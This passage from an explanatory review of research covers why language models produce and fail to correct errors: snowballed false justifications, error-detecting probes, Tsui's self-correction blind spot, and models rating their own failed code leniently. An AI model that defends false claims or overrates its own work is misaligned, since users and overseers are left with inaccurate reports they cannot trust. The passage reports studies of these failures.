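- The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another. The answer was again always no.

A model that gets one of these questions wrong can support its answer only with a false claim, for example about a factorisation, a senator or a flight. Zhang and colleagues extracted these claims and asked the same model about each one in a new session.

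GPT-4 opened with Yes or No 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time. Both models were usually wrong and always went on to justify their wrong answers.

| Model | Question set | Wrong answers out of 500 | Wrong answers whose supporting claim the model later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Primes | 339 | 125 (37%) |
| ChatGPT | Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) |
| ChatGPT | Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) |
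| GPT-4 | Primes | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 442 | 417 (94%) |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%. (The first figure should be 66%, because the paper prints 98 out of 153 as 68.6%.)

In one example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. Showing that 9677 is prime by trial division takes 25 divisions, one for each prime up to its square root, which is about 98. Rejecting GPT-4's explanation takes one, because dividing 9677 by 13 leaves a remainder of 5. The last digits are also enough to reject it, because 3 × 5 ends in 5 and 9677 ends in 7. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

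The recognition rates for primes may overstate how well models recognize their errors. Every number in the set was prime, so the right answer to any proposed factor was no, and a model inclined to say no would score well without doing any division. The senator questions are less open to this objection because some of the details were true. For example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. When questioned separately, it confirmed the state but said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin College.

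The high error rates also need careful interpretation because every question in a set had the same correct answer. A model that habitually said no to questions about primes would get nearly all of them wrong, even if it could work out the right answers.

### Why one token is too little for a long calculation

A model does a fixed amount of work for each token because the input always passes through the same stack of layers. Each layer can build only on the layers below it. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the stack allows, the model has to spread it over several tokens and write down intermediate results. When a model's answer opens with "No", it has produced that word without writing down any intermediate results first.

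Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, cannot solve large enough instances of certain problems in a single step. Finding a route through a set of flights is one of these problems, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. Merrill and Sabharwal did not show that 12 flights are too many.

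A model can do at least two steps of reasoning in a single pass. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and then wrote "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, it wrote "Sacramento". How many more steps a model can do in one pass probably depends on the problem and on what the model has learned.

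Reasoning before answering removed most of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4 and ChatGPT got every senator question right. On the prime questions, GPT-4's errors fell from 374 to 37 and ChatGPT's from 339 to 2. On the flight questions, GPT-4's errors fell from 442 to 21 and ChatGPT's from 410 to 139.

But of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 still involved a claim that it rejected when asked separately. A false step inside the reasoning can have the same effect as a false first word. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were only two, and then had to supply a third, to city C. It could identify that flight as invalid in a new session. Choosing tokens more randomly did not help either, since even an unusual first word commits the model to something.

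### Snowballing in newer models

The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are long out of date. Reasoning models now write out their working without being told to, and they sometimes correct themselves partway through. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small DeepSeek model working on maths problems that contained irrelevant information. Using this information sometimes led the model to check its reasoning and try to repair it. But later in the same reasoning, it tended to draw on its earlier false steps again, even after briefly reaching correct ones.

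For longer factual answers, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, followed the process token by token in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, with their reasoning mode off. The method compares the model with a stronger one reading the same text. If the model gives a possible next token *x* the probability p_M(x) and the stronger model gives it p_O(x), their disagreement about that token is

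δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x).

The average squared disagreement, over the tokens that the first model might choose, then splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ).

The first part is the square of the average disagreement. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the possible tokens. The model's own uncertainty is separate and depends only on p_M.

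All three measures jump at the first false claim in a response. The model's uncertainty falls halfway back within one token, while the average disagreement and the risk take three to five tokens to do so. The faster fall in uncertainty makes sense because the text after an invented name can be easy to predict. For example, the bracket after the invented function `drop_repeats` is no harder to predict than the bracket after a real function. A system that monitors only uncertainty would therefore have very little time to detect the error.

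False claims also tended to follow other false claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and in the 8-billion-parameter version it was 1.71 times as likely. An intervention suggests that this is not only because neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure subject. When Chakrabarti used the stronger model to reduce the risk after a first false claim, without changing the average disagreement, the rate of false claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%. The later errors were therefore partly avoidable, though the experiment required a better model running alongside.

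Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, in the sense that their accuracy deteriorates more within a response. On one set of open-ended questions, the largest Qwen3 model was still more accurate overall, supporting 75% of its claims compared with 37% for the smallest. But the largest model's rate of false claims started at about 11% and rose by roughly 150% by the end of the response, while the smallest model's rate started at 63% and rose by 14%. The study covers English factual prose, so the pattern may not hold for code or conversation.

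### After: having the model or a classifier judge the answer

The simplest way to test whether a model can recognize an error in a finished answer is to ask it whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt with two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). This method needs no special training, but it worked poorly without examples in the prompt, and P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples, the probabilities matched the actual success rates reasonably well. In tests on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks, the largest model's answers with P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

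Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are difficult to judge because they lie close to the boundary between answers it would accept and answers it would reject. Even its wrong answers were plausible enough for it to write. Showing a model five of its answers to the same question helped it judge any one of them, though it helped less with code and long mathematical solutions.

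Another approach uses the model's hidden states rather than its stated judgment. Researchers collect hidden states from answers they have marked right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Despite the paper's title, a probe can't show that a model intends to deceive. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), Duan, Yang and Tam also found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differed between genuine and fabricated responses.

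Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, then examined where in a response the signal is strongest. They applied the probe at different tokens in the responses of four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to ten sets of questions. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the answer is only "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

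| Source of the judgment | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

A fair signal of whether the model will make an error is already present before the response begins. The signal weakens as the model writes, then peaks at the answer, when the wrong word is already in the text. *HARISSA* has since confirmed part of this pattern, finding that the hidden state after an answer predicts correctness better than the state before it. The improvement is much larger for maths than for trivia, perhaps because the rest of a maths problem contains more that a wrong answer could contradict.

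In the same study, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. The model could produce the right answer, and its hidden states contained information that helped distinguish it from wrong ones, but the model usually wrote something else.

Probes trained on one kind of task did not pick up a general signal for truth. On other kinds of task, they rarely did better than a simple measure based on the probabilities of the output tokens. They transferred best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

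### Errors that a model can check and errors of recall

How far these experiments support the claim that "the model knew" depends on the kind of error. GPT-4 could check the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677 with a single multiplication, which is simpler than testing whether 9677 is prime and needs no new facts. It could also check an invented flight against the list in the prompt. The everyday account is right that the model could have found such errors. But Zhang and colleagues' results do not show that GPT-4 had already done the multiplication when it wrote "No", or even when it wrote down the factors, because the later session gave it a different and easier task.

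A model cannot calculate whether Karpathy wrote a certain paper or Rowbank has a certain function. It has to recall such facts, and a second attempt draws on the same training as the first. A narrower question sometimes still helps, as it did with Hale, because the model's associations with the senator's name are more reliable than those with the original combination of state and college. It did not help with Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina. GPT-4 had falsely said that Smith attended Dartmouth College, and when asked separately it confirmed the claim and added that he graduated in 1917. GPT-4 recognised a smaller share of its false claims on the senators set than on any other.

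Longer reasoning has the same limitation. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the model gpt-oss-20b guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". With more reasoning, it referred to the man's CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could open, and invented details that agreed with the guess. It became more confident but was still wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two evaluations in which reasoning models fabricated more on factual questions than other models did. These results don't show that newer reasoning models do the same, but any model that has to answer from memory still faces this difficulty.

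In some recall errors, the model has the right answer among its candidates. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models at the point where they commit to an answer. In 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned versions' errors, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2, and this share rose with model size. Instruction tuning made the larger models concentrate more probability on one first token.

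The paper's subtitle describes this as misfiring "despite knowing the answer", which is too strong. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.6 contains some useful information, but nothing evident would make it choose the less likely answer. In the remaining 53% to 84% of errors, the right answer's probability was below even this threshold.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to say correctly that Obama studied there, or to say incorrectly that he was born there. By contrast, a model with no information about a Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland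 without relying on her name.

To separate errors based on an association with the subject from other errors, researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if it depended on the name at least about as strongly as correct answers did on average. In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors met this criterion. A probe distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.93, but reached at most 0.69 for the associated errors. The probability of the answer distinguished associated errors from correct answers no better than chance.

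Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the attention test partly produces the similarity between associated errors and correct recall, but changing other parts of the computation gave the same result. The study covers only two small models and short factual completions, so it doesn't overturn the stronger results for maths. It fits well with the Karpathy case, in which a familiar name led to a paper from the right field but by the wrong people. It also suggests that fabrications about obscure subjects are the easiest to detect. Errors without an association made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects. For the most popular subjects, they made up 34%, and errors with an association made up another 14%.

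For associated errors, it is hard to argue that the model already had the information to avoid the mistake. It retrieves a false connection in much the same way as it retrieves a true one, and it may well give the same answer if asked again in a new conversation.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

Even a good probe does not show that a model can act on what the probe detects. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked as right or wrong, so it learns which patterns in the model's hidden states go with errors. This training does not change the model, and the patterns may have no effect on what the model writes.

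The experiments on familiar names are better evidence that models use such signals, because changing the features changed whether the models declined to answer. But a signal that affects one behaviour may have little effect on another. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, song or city. It leaned towards yes even for names it had got every fact wrong about, although its features distinguished those names from familiar ones. Strengthening the relevant features changed its response only slightly.

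Orgad and colleagues found a similar gap. On maths problems, the probe on Mistral reached 0.92, while the model's own judgment, measured by P(True), was at chance. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on marked answers to the same kind of problem, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that P(True) depends heavily on examples. Still, asking this model whether its solution was right would have revealed almost nothing, even though its hidden states contained the information.

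Chakrabarti goes further and describes the risk after a false claim as invisible to the model. This holds for detectors that use only the model's output probabilities. One such method samples several responses and measures how much their meanings differ. Its warning signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a run. But the model's hidden states contain more information than its output probabilities, so they could still contain a warning signal.

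Further training can sometimes make a model act on a signal of error. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions where its wrong answer had not relied on the subject's name, and to keep answering those it had got right. It then declined 82% of new questions of the first kind, but also 29.5% of questions that it had previously answered correctly. It declined only 28% of those on which it had made an associated error. Training directly on associated errors raised that figure to 33%, so even a model that had learned to decline would often still repeat a mistake like the one about Obama's birthplace.

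## Why a model corrects an error in a user's message but not in its own

If a user writes that 1 + 1 = 3, a chat model will usually point out the mistake. If the same statement appears in the model's own reply, the model often continues without correcting it. Whether a model corrects an error therefore seems to depend partly on whose text contains it, not only on whether the model can recognise it.

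### The same error in two places

Tsui measured this difference with *Self-Correction Bench*, first released in July 2025 and since revised. Every item has two versions. In one, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3", and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and Tsui puts the wrong answer at the start of the model's turn, as if the model had written it. The model then continues from there. The two versions use the same wording and differ only in where the label that opens the model's turn appears.

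A model might leave an error in its own text simply because it doesn't know the right answer. The version with the error in the user's message shows how often it does know, and the self-correction blind spot compares the two results:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on errors in its own text ÷ accuracy on the same errors in the user's message)

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, reached the right answer for 90.6% of simple errors in the user's message and 46.2% of the same errors in its own text. Its blind spot, the proportion by which its success rate fell on its own text, is 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 0.49. A blind spot of zero would mean the location made no difference, and a negative one would mean the model did better on its own text.

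The benchmark has three sets of problems. SCLI5 consists of one-step slips, such as a sum that is off by one or the wrong next letter of the alphabet. For GSM8K-SC, a language model planted one mistake in each solution to a school-level word problem. PRM800K-SC has harder mathematics and more realistic errors. In one problem, a committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent sits at a round table, and members of each party sit together. The flawed solution counts 60 ways to order the five Democrats instead of 120, repeats the mistake for the Republicans, and gets 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

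The table gives average accuracy for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, or with their reasoning mode off.

| Problems | Items | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own text | Own text, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but models differed widely. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the one-step slips in its own text, while Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4% of those in its own. However, Llama 4 Scout corrected just 24% of the mistakes planted in its own solutions to word problems.

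Closed models had the same weakness. Claude 3.5 Haiku's blind spot was 16% on the one-step slips, 63% on the word problems and 79% on the hardest set. For Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, the figures were 57%, 33% and 34%. The problem also appears outside arithmetic. In a task that involved tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of errors in the user's message but 9.6% of those in its own text.

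Part of the gap may arise because a model that has just written "The answer is 3" will most likely end its turn, since its answer is already complete. A model always replies to a user's message, however, and a reply to a question has to say something about the answer. The low scores on one-step problems could therefore partly measure how readily a model stops writing. This can't fully explain the gap on longer problems, where the model often has more steps to write after an error.

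Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was slightly better at correcting errors in its own text than in the user's on both the word problems and the hardest set. The Qwen3 models are a useful comparison because each can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of errors in its own text with the mode off and 89.4% with it on, so it evidently had the knowledge it needed in both cases.

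### Training conversations without corrections

Tsui traces the blind spot to the conversations that developers use for fine-tuning. People who write example replies submit finished work, so they delete a wrong sum instead of leaving it in and correcting it later in the reply. Raters are also unlikely to prefer a reply that includes both the mistake and the correction. As a result, the training examples contain many replies to other people's mistakes but almost none in which the writer corrects a mistake made earlier in the same reply.

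To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm". In four widely used fine-tuning datasets without reasoning traces, the median example contained none of these words, and the 95th percentile was one. In two datasets of text generated by reasoning models, the medians ranged from about 30 to 170. The comparison is crude, since "however" often doesn't introduce a correction and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies. Still, with a median of zero, the first four datasets probably contain few corrections that use these words.

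A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short examples from one of the reasoning datasets and ran the benchmark again. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model can't have improved mainly by learning more mathematics. A comparison with training on the same data without the correction traces suggests that the corrections caused a large share of the effect. The examples without those traces still included working through multiple-choice options and eliminating the wrong ones, a skill similar to correcting errors.

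The blind spot is a ratio, however, so it also shrinks if a model gets worse at correcting users' errors. The underlying accuracies show that this happened to some extent.

| Problems | User's message, before | User's message, after | Own text, before | Own text, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 97% | 35% |
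| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 89% | 21% |

After training, the model's accuracy at correcting errors in the user's message fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points on SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC. Had that accuracy stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 22% instead of 9% on SCLI5, and 44% instead of 35% on GSM8K-SC. Most of the improvement is still real, because the model became much better at correcting its own errors on all three sets.

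The ratio can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model's unused ability to correct errors look larger than it is. Before training, this model could correct only 18.1% of the errors on the hardest problems when they came from the user, so its blind spot of 89% on those problems reflected little unused ability.

### A direction for the role, and the word "Wait"

Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At the last token of each error, Tsui recorded the hidden state *h* in both versions of the item and took the difference between the averages:

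*d* = mean(*h* in own text) − mean(*h* in user's message).

Tsui calls *d* the conversational-role direction. If *d* affects behaviour, subtracting it while the model reads an error in its own text should make the model respond more as if the user had written the error. The subtraction changes the model's state from *h* to *h* − *s* × *d*, where *s* sets the strength.

On the word problems, steering with this direction at a strength of 3 raised Llama's accuracy on its own text from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random direction of the same size had no effect, and steering the opposite way reduced accuracy to zero. The direction also worked on the hardest set, although Tsui computed it only from word problems. At a strength of 5, Llama sometimes wrote the label that opens a model's turn before making its correction, as though it were answering its own earlier text as a message.

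This is good evidence that the representation of the role influences correction in these two models, but it accounts for only part of the gap. Llama corrected 65.2% of the same word-problem errors when they appeared in the user's message, so steering at a strength of 3 closed a little over a third of the gap. For Qwen on the one-step slips, where the blind spot was already small, steering had no clear effect.

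*d* also does not isolate the model's sense of who wrote the text. Moving an error from the user's message to the model's turn changes both its label and its position relative to the boundary between turns, and the design can't vary these separately. Tsui acknowledges this and claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

A much simpler intervention, which required no training, had a larger effect. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own text, the blind spot fell by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. With "Wait", the ordinary version of Microsoft's phi-4 corrected 70.1% of errors in its own text, up from 32.5%, almost matching the reasoning version's 70.7%.

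The word "Wait" hardly moves the hidden states along the role direction. Its effect was equivalent to steering at a strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. Tsui therefore concludes that "Wait" works almost independently of that direction, probably through an association learned in pretraining, where "wait" often precedes second thoughts. The word also keeps the model from ending its turn, which would matter if stopping early causes some of the failures.

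Every item in these tests contains an error, so the tests can't show what "Wait" does to right answers. Lee's arithmetic for challenges includes both how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. These tests measure only the first, so a word that made a model doubt everything would score very well.

### Errors that the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that someone other than the model wrote and inserted. Tsui chose this method to give every model the same errors, but it makes the figure a poor guide to ordinary use. A model may be shown errors it would never have made, and these are presumably easier for it to recognise.

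Tsui therefore also collected wrong answers from three small models and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. On factual questions, where errors are closest to fabrication, Qwen2.5 7B corrected 5.3% of 76 errors and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of 130.

This is a minimum for the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, because a model can know the answer and still fail to correct a user. Still, changing the label let the models correct most inserted errors but left more than 89% of their own errors uncorrected, so missing knowledge may matter more than the label in these cases. The samples are small, the models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some of the problems were at olympiad level. Without the olympiad-level problems, the correction rates on one of the two collections rose to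 between 10% and 13%.

A model's own errors are concentrated on questions it finds hard, increasingly so as the model improves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models on their own mistakes. A DeepSeek model got 94% of the problems right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors when asked to reconsider, while the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. A strong model is likely to fail again on the few problems it gets wrong.

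It would help to know whether the model in the Rowbank exchange would reject its invented function, `drop_repeats`, if the user mentioned it. Most of the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested rejected package names they had invented themselves when asked about them directly, but most of those that Dasu and colleagues studied accepted a false name in a user's request for code. Putting a false name in the user's message doesn't seem to be enough to make a model reject it if the message takes the name for granted.

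Wrong suggestions from users can also mislead strong models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro problems along with a wrong answer, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning and 40% on coding. Where possible, the wrong answer was the model's own most frequent mistake, so it was an error the model already tended to make. This may explain why users' errors did so much more damage here than in Tsui's tests. The blind spot therefore doesn't mean that models reliably resist errors in users' messages, although they correct many of them.

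### Naming the error and reaching the right answer

A model can also fix an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separated the two outcomes. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and kept only the problems on which the model carried on without flagging it. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they also repeated the false step word for word elsewhere in the conversation, as a user message, a calculator tool result, or a system message marked as memory.

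In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these copies made the model significantly more likely to say that the step was wrong. The best copies raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The table shows the results on arithmetic problems for two of the models, with 30 problems each.

| Where the copy appeared | Qwen2.5 72B: named the error | Qwen2.5 72B: right final answer | Llama 3.3 70B: named the error | Llama 3.3 70B: right final answer |
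|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| User's message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Tool result | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Memory | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

Without a copy, Llama never named the error, yet it reached the right answer on 70% of the problems. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to treat a sentence in their own reasoning as something they could single out and reject. They call the missing property addressability. Telling Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help; it named the error on only 3% of the problems.

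If a reply gives a wrong intermediate value and then the right answer without explaining the change, readers may be confused, and anyone who copies the intermediate value still gets the error. But a model that silently recalculates is less limited than one that can't correct itself at all.

The evidence that the label is responsible is weaker than the paper suggests. Repeating the false step inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the naming rate by only 7 points, but putting the copy in a plain wrapper with no role raised it from 17% to as much as 40%. With a user's message the rate was 43%, a difference of one problem out of 30. With a system message it was 70% when the tag was the word "memory", but only 30% when the tag was the nonsense word "xqzy". For Qwen, setting the claim apart from the surrounding text and describing it as a memory seem to have mattered more than the role. Chen and colleagues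 did not test the same wrappers on Llama, for which the user's message made a much bigger difference.

The request to audit may explain why the final answers were stable, while in Tsui's results the role strongly affected whether the model ended up with the right answer. Every run in the table included an instruction to look for and correct wrong intermediate results, but Tsui's models received no such request. In a separate test with a neutral prompt, on problems that Qwen had originally solved, it adopted a false step from its own reasoning 83% of the time, compared with at most 3% when the same step came from a user, a tool or memory. Asking a model to check its work may therefore be enough to improve many of its final answers, even if the model doesn't say what was wrong.

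In both studies, reasoning training largely removed the problem. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the error every time, with or without a copy.

### Leniency towards one's own work

A model that overrates its own text would be less likely to correct it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models overrate their own code. They asked models to fix reported problems in real software projects and to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each fix was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. The model rated its code sometimes in the conversation where it had written it, and sometimes in a new conversation where the same code appeared in a user's message.

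When GPT-5 rated code fixes in a new conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated code from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single turn. It was more lenient toward failed fixes, whose scores rose more than those of working ones.

The model had made these errors itself, so the result complements Tsui's, which used inserted errors. The bias was much weaker when the researchers placed another model's code in the assistant's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code as accurately there as in a user's message. Inserted errors are also text that the model didn't write, so this leniency can't explain most of the blind spot for them. It could add to the blind spot in ordinary use, and a benchmark of inserted errors would miss that effect.

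In a related test on insecure code, telling a model in the prompt that it had written the code made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias in this test, although it had a large effect on the blind spot. The bias and the blind spot may well have different causes, and rating finished code is also a different task from continuing a flawed calculation.

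One possible remedy is to start a new conversation, where GPT-5's ratings were more accurate. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) puts writing and reviewing in separate sessions, on the idea that work presented as outside input no longer triggers the blind spot. This remains a hypothesis, since the study did not measure the blind spot directly.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found a related tendency to keep earlier choices on factual questions. Its main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model then received a second message, which in most conditions contained advice attributed to another model, and gave a final answer. It switched answers 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible in the conversation, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers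 had replaced that answer with "xx".

When the model could see its earlier answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer, although the researchers had designed the questions so that it would get about a quarter of them wrong. The bias largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. It isn't clear why stating who wrote the answer mattered here but not in the code ratings. When the answer was hidden, some of the changes were random variation between two attempts at the same question, so a higher rate of change doesn't by itself mean better judgment.

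### Other reasons why errors persist

An alternative to the training-data explanation is that a language model continues the text it has, and text with mistakes is often followed by more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this on tasks with many turns by varying the number of errors in the model's history. The more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling histories full of their own mistakes. This effect resembles snowballing, except that the later errors don't have to support the earlier ones.

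The two explanations are compatible. A tendency to continue in the same manner could come from pretraining, and examples of correction could teach a model to stop doing so. Tsui's fine-tuning experiment shows that a few thousand examples are enough to change the behaviour of one small model, but it doesn't show that the lack of such examples was the only cause of the original behaviour.

Recognising an error doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models were shown a failed attempt at a puzzle that involved combining numbers to make 24. Even when gpt-oss-20B explicitly judged the attempt incorrect, it did much worse than when it was shown no attempt. Models from the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they had without the failed attempt. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found a similar gap between detecting and repairing errors when the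 errors were the models' own. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but repaired only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and repaired 29.1%, presumably because it sometimes solved the problem again without noticing the error.

### The everyday case

*Self-Correction Bench* tests cases where the error is in the user's message and cases where the model continues from an error in its own message with no one objecting. Neither matches the Rowbank exchange, where the error stayed in the model's own message and the user then objected to it in a new one. Tsui's results are relevant to the first half of that exchange, in which the model goes on to explain `drop_repeats` instead of withdrawing it, but much less relevant to why the complaint worked.

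The studies by Khullar et al., Kumaran et al. and Chen et al. come closer, since a new message follows the model's own text. The message is a request for a rating in Khullar's study and advice about a choice between two options in Kumaran's. In the runs where Chen et al. used a user message, it contained only the false step, so the user appeared to assert that 5 × 16 = 96, whereas a real user who objects would say that this is wrong.

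An objection may still work partly in the way Chen and colleagues propose. By writing that `drop_repeats` does not exist, the user repeats the name in a separate message and gives the model a definite claim to respond to. But the user also reports that the code failed and shows that they want a different answer. Either of these could produce a correction even if the label had no effect. To separate these explanations, researchers have to leave the error in the model's own message and vary what the user says next.

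## What a user's challenge changes

Tran ran such an experiment with short factual questions, keeping the question and the model's first answer fixed while varying the user's second message. The user could ask for the answer again, agree with it, object to it, or state an answer of their own, right or wrong, with or without an objection. Tran scored only the answer in the model's reply and ignored any apology.

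### The objection and the supplied answer

Qwen2.5-7B at first got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong. The table shows how many of those answers each kind of message changed.

| User's second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
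| Bare challenge | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

When the user stated the right answer, adding an objection raised the number of repairs only from 57 to 65. An objection with no answer repaired 12 errors and cost 71 right answers, which halved the model's accuracy. (Most of the 15 losses in the fifth row are scoring errors, because the model's first answer was a looser version of the right one.)

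The request to answer again may have discouraged revision because it included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong. But when the request was just "Again, briefly", the model corrected only four errors and abandoned 12 right answers. Everyday wording also made little difference. The model corrected errors on 29.5% of all questions after "I think it's" followed by the right answer, and on 4.5% after "I think you might be off".

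Other models and question sets gave similar results. In the comparisons Tran tabulates, models corrected between 0 and 11 answers out of 200 when asked again, and between 48 and 116 when the user objected and gave the right answer.

Bare challenges hurt accuracy partly because replacing a right answer always produces a wrong one, while replacing a wrong answer helps only if the model finds the right one among many candidates. In Lee's terms, the bare challenge turned 15% of wrong answers right and 60% of right answers wrong. At those rates, it would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 20% of the challenged answers were right.

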